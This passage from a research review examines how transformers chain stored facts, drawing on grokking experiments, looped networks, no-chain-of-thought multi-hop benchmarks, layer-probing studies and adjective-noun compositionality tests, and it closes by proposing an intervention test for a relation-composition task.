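The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call existence proofs. Dallas is also a very well-known city, so the trace is weak evidence of how the model handles facts that were rare in its training data.

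### How a network learns to join two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world to see where such a path comes from. The world has 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a random other entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. A two-hop item gives an entity and two relations, and the model must predict the entity they lead to, as in "Barack's wife is born in".

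The training data contained all the individual facts and many two-hop items. But 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, like "jump" in SCAN.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training items right but at most 9.2% of new two-hop items, even when both facts had appeared in other combinations during training. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps the network solved almost all of these new items. Dziri and colleagues had looked for this effect, called grokking, in multiplication but had not found it. On items made from facts that had appeared in training only on their own, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

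As in the experiments with pictures, more data of the same kind did not help. The speed of learning depended on the ratio of two-hop items to single facts. With 18 two-hop items for every fact, the network solved 96.7% of the new items before it finished fitting its training data.

The failure on the remaining facts comes from the order of the network's layers. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. In this eight-layer network, the first five layers looked up the first fact and found the intermediate entity, and the later layers looked up the second fact. Because facts are stored in the weights, the later layers need their own copy of any fact they use. Training encouraged such copies only for facts that occurred as the second step of a training item. The other facts were stored only in the early layers, which the text had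 already passed through by the time the network found the intermediate entity.

A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network to compare two entities, for example by age, and unlike on the first task, the networks generalised systematically to facts that had appeared in training only on their own. A network can look up both ages at the same time in its early layers and compare them in the later ones, so it needs no second copy of the facts.

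### Reusing the same layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same design but tested the two positions separately. They also trained a looped network, whose last four layers share their weights with the first four, so both steps can use the same stored facts. In the table, a "practised" fact is one that occurred in two-hop training items.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network (%) |
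|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | perfect after long training | 100 |
| Met only alone | Practised | improves later in training | 97 |
| Practised | Met only alone | stays near chance | 97 |
| Met only alone | Met only alone | stays near chance | 84 |

The ordinary network fails only when the second fact is unpractised, as the layer-order explanation predicts. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this explanation by giving the later layers extra training on the unpractised facts, presented in the network's internal format instead of as words. Scores on the two failing kinds of item rose substantially, even though this training contained no two-hop items. The network had already learned the facts but could not use them in its later layers.

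Looping also helped with natural-language questions built from a large encyclopaedic graph, though less. The looped network got 79% right when only the second fact was unpractised, and 66% when both were.

### Whether the learned path transfers to new facts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that looping does not produce a general rule for joining facts. They built a world of the same size (2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, with 5% of the facts held out of the two-hop items) and used transformers that reuse their layers. The networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, they began to find the right intermediate entity even for held-out facts, but they needed more than a million steps in all to use it reliably.

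The researchers then gave another network extra two-hop items that paired each held-out fact with a familiar one, with the held-out fact as the first hop in some and the second in others. This network developed the same internal path within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early for well-practised facts and that long training gradually connects the other facts to it, so grokking does not bring a new way of reasoning.

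When the extra items covered only the second position, the network's scores rose late in training, as in grokking, but its right answers did not pass through the correct intermediate entity. The scores alone were not enough to tell this network from one that joins the facts.

He and colleagues also continued training their finished networks on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and two-hop items about the old ones. Networks with the proper path could often use a new fact at once if it came first in a question. If it came second, they still found the intermediate entity but failed to complete the answer. Networks with the false path memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. So layer sharing largely fixes the problem for facts learned from the start, but much less for facts learned later. He and colleagues tested only networks that share layers, and they did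 not try every way of adding training items.

A network that can use a fact as the first step of an inference but not as the second has the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said real minds do not have. The way the network stores facts explains this gap.

### Two-hop answers without written steps

These networks are tiny and were trained only on facts about an invented world. Tracing a path in a very large model is much harder, so researchers more often test such models by requiring an answer without written steps. Any joining of facts must then happen inside the network.

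*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), describes a test in which models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts, which they could not have met in pretraining, through extra training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. The layer explanation would lead us to expect this if the real facts had already appeared in many combinations during pretraining, though the experiment did not look inside the models.

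Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), used real facts but left out questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Their ability to combine facts is therefore not general, since it depends heavily on the type of intermediate answer.

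More recent models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The questions combine facts that rarely appear together, and always guessing the most likely answer scores below 5%. The table shows the percentage that each of three models answered correctly.

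| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did clearly better than chance on four steps. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which are irrelevant to the question but give the network more tokens to process before it answers. Adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so any answer that came with reasoning was counted as wrong. There is a small chance that unreported reasoning inflated the scores.

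GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) asked it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol about a capital whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani then made the capital harder and harder to identify.

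| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20 | 0 |

From an informal test of 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times, Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The table shows some prompts that Subramani found especially instructive. The estimates are consistent with a more systematic result in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), where GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100% on a lookup test with chains of up to ten steps.

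Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer and that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Zhang and colleagues' work on small networks makes that plausible. But Raschka treats the design as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, and Subramani reports that OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence instead.

Even when a model joins several facts internally, it may not do so step by step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied how GPT-J and Llama 3 8B handle questions of two to four steps. To find out what information the model's internal state contained at a given layer, they copied that state into another prompt and read what the model then wrote. On two-step questions, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one, as the Dallas trace would suggest. On four-step questions in Llama 3,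 the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer at about layer 6.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many things that might be relevant, including possible final answers, and the later layers select among them. If so, a model can get a long question right partly by choosing from answers it has recalled. The evidence is only suggestive, because readings from early layers are noisy and these come only from questions the model got right. Still, they show that a mechanism found on two-step questions need not carry over to longer ones.

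### What models represent and what they do

A network may also contain the right information and still give wrong answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two directly in 12 open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used three tests of how an adjective or a compound changes the meaning of a noun:

- Someone who sets a new record sets a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief need not be the arrest of a thief.
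- A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

The models' answers were erratic. On the first test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, and its instruction-trained version scored 18. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones. For the first two tests, Dhar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal states. For the third, they compared the similarity of those states. Both methods gave above-chance results in all the models, and the results varied little with size or instruction training.

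The researchers conclude that models reliably represent how the words combine but do not consistently use this in their answers. However, some of the models' scores may reflect a fixed preference for "yes" or "no" rather than anything about composition. On the second test, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33. With the measure used, a model that always gives the same answer gets this score on a balanced yes-or-no test. Three models also share the score of 78.49 on the first test.

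The internal evidence from Dhar and colleagues is also weaker than that for the Dallas sentence. A classifier can find information in a network that the network never uses, and they say their method cannot show whether the network uses the information. Lindsey and colleagues changed the internal state and saw the answer change with it, which is much better evidence of use.

A traced path shows that a model can combine parts in a certain way on the prompts the researchers examined, but not that it uses the same path for rarer facts, longer chains or other kinds of question. The small networks, for example, could compare ages but could not chain facts. Failing to find a path also does not show that there is none, since current tools miss much of what a network does.

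### When the facts are in the prompt

In all these experiments, the network had to retrieve facts from its weights. In CGGC, the links are in the prompt, and the network can attend to them from any layer, so it does not need a copy stored at the right depth. Wang and colleagues' explanation of why chains fail therefore does not apply directly.

The task is still hard when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave seven short sentences to models of up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Three sentences gave a person's birth year, three said that two people were born in the same year, and the last asked for a birth year that the prompt gave only indirectly. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but no model beat guessing reliably, and adding 500 tokens of background text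 removed most of the advantage over guessing. The open models in CGGC were about the same size as these.

Larger models can do such lookups. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all possible facts for each step. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, it correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones, without writing out any steps. As Greenblatt points out, this only requires matching identical pieces of text.

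Researchers have begun to study how models do this kind of task internally. Zhang and colleagues cite *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, a 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues on questions whose facts are in the prompt. Those questions ask for one missing piece of information, whereas a CGGC item asks for a sentence that expresses relations the prompt already states. Fu and Frank analysed only the sentences the models wrote.

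A finding about poetry may be closer to what CGGC requires. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line. Changing these features at that point changed the line's last word. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. A model that has to fit pizza, cheese and oven into one sentence might similarly choose a scene before it writes the first word.

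The same kind of intervention could test whether a model uses the graph in CGGC. Researchers could replace the internal representation of AtLocation with that of another relation, such as UsedFor, keep the three concepts the same, and see whether the model's sentence changes to match the new relation. If it did, they could check whether the replacement works equally well for pairs of relations that the demonstrations never combine.
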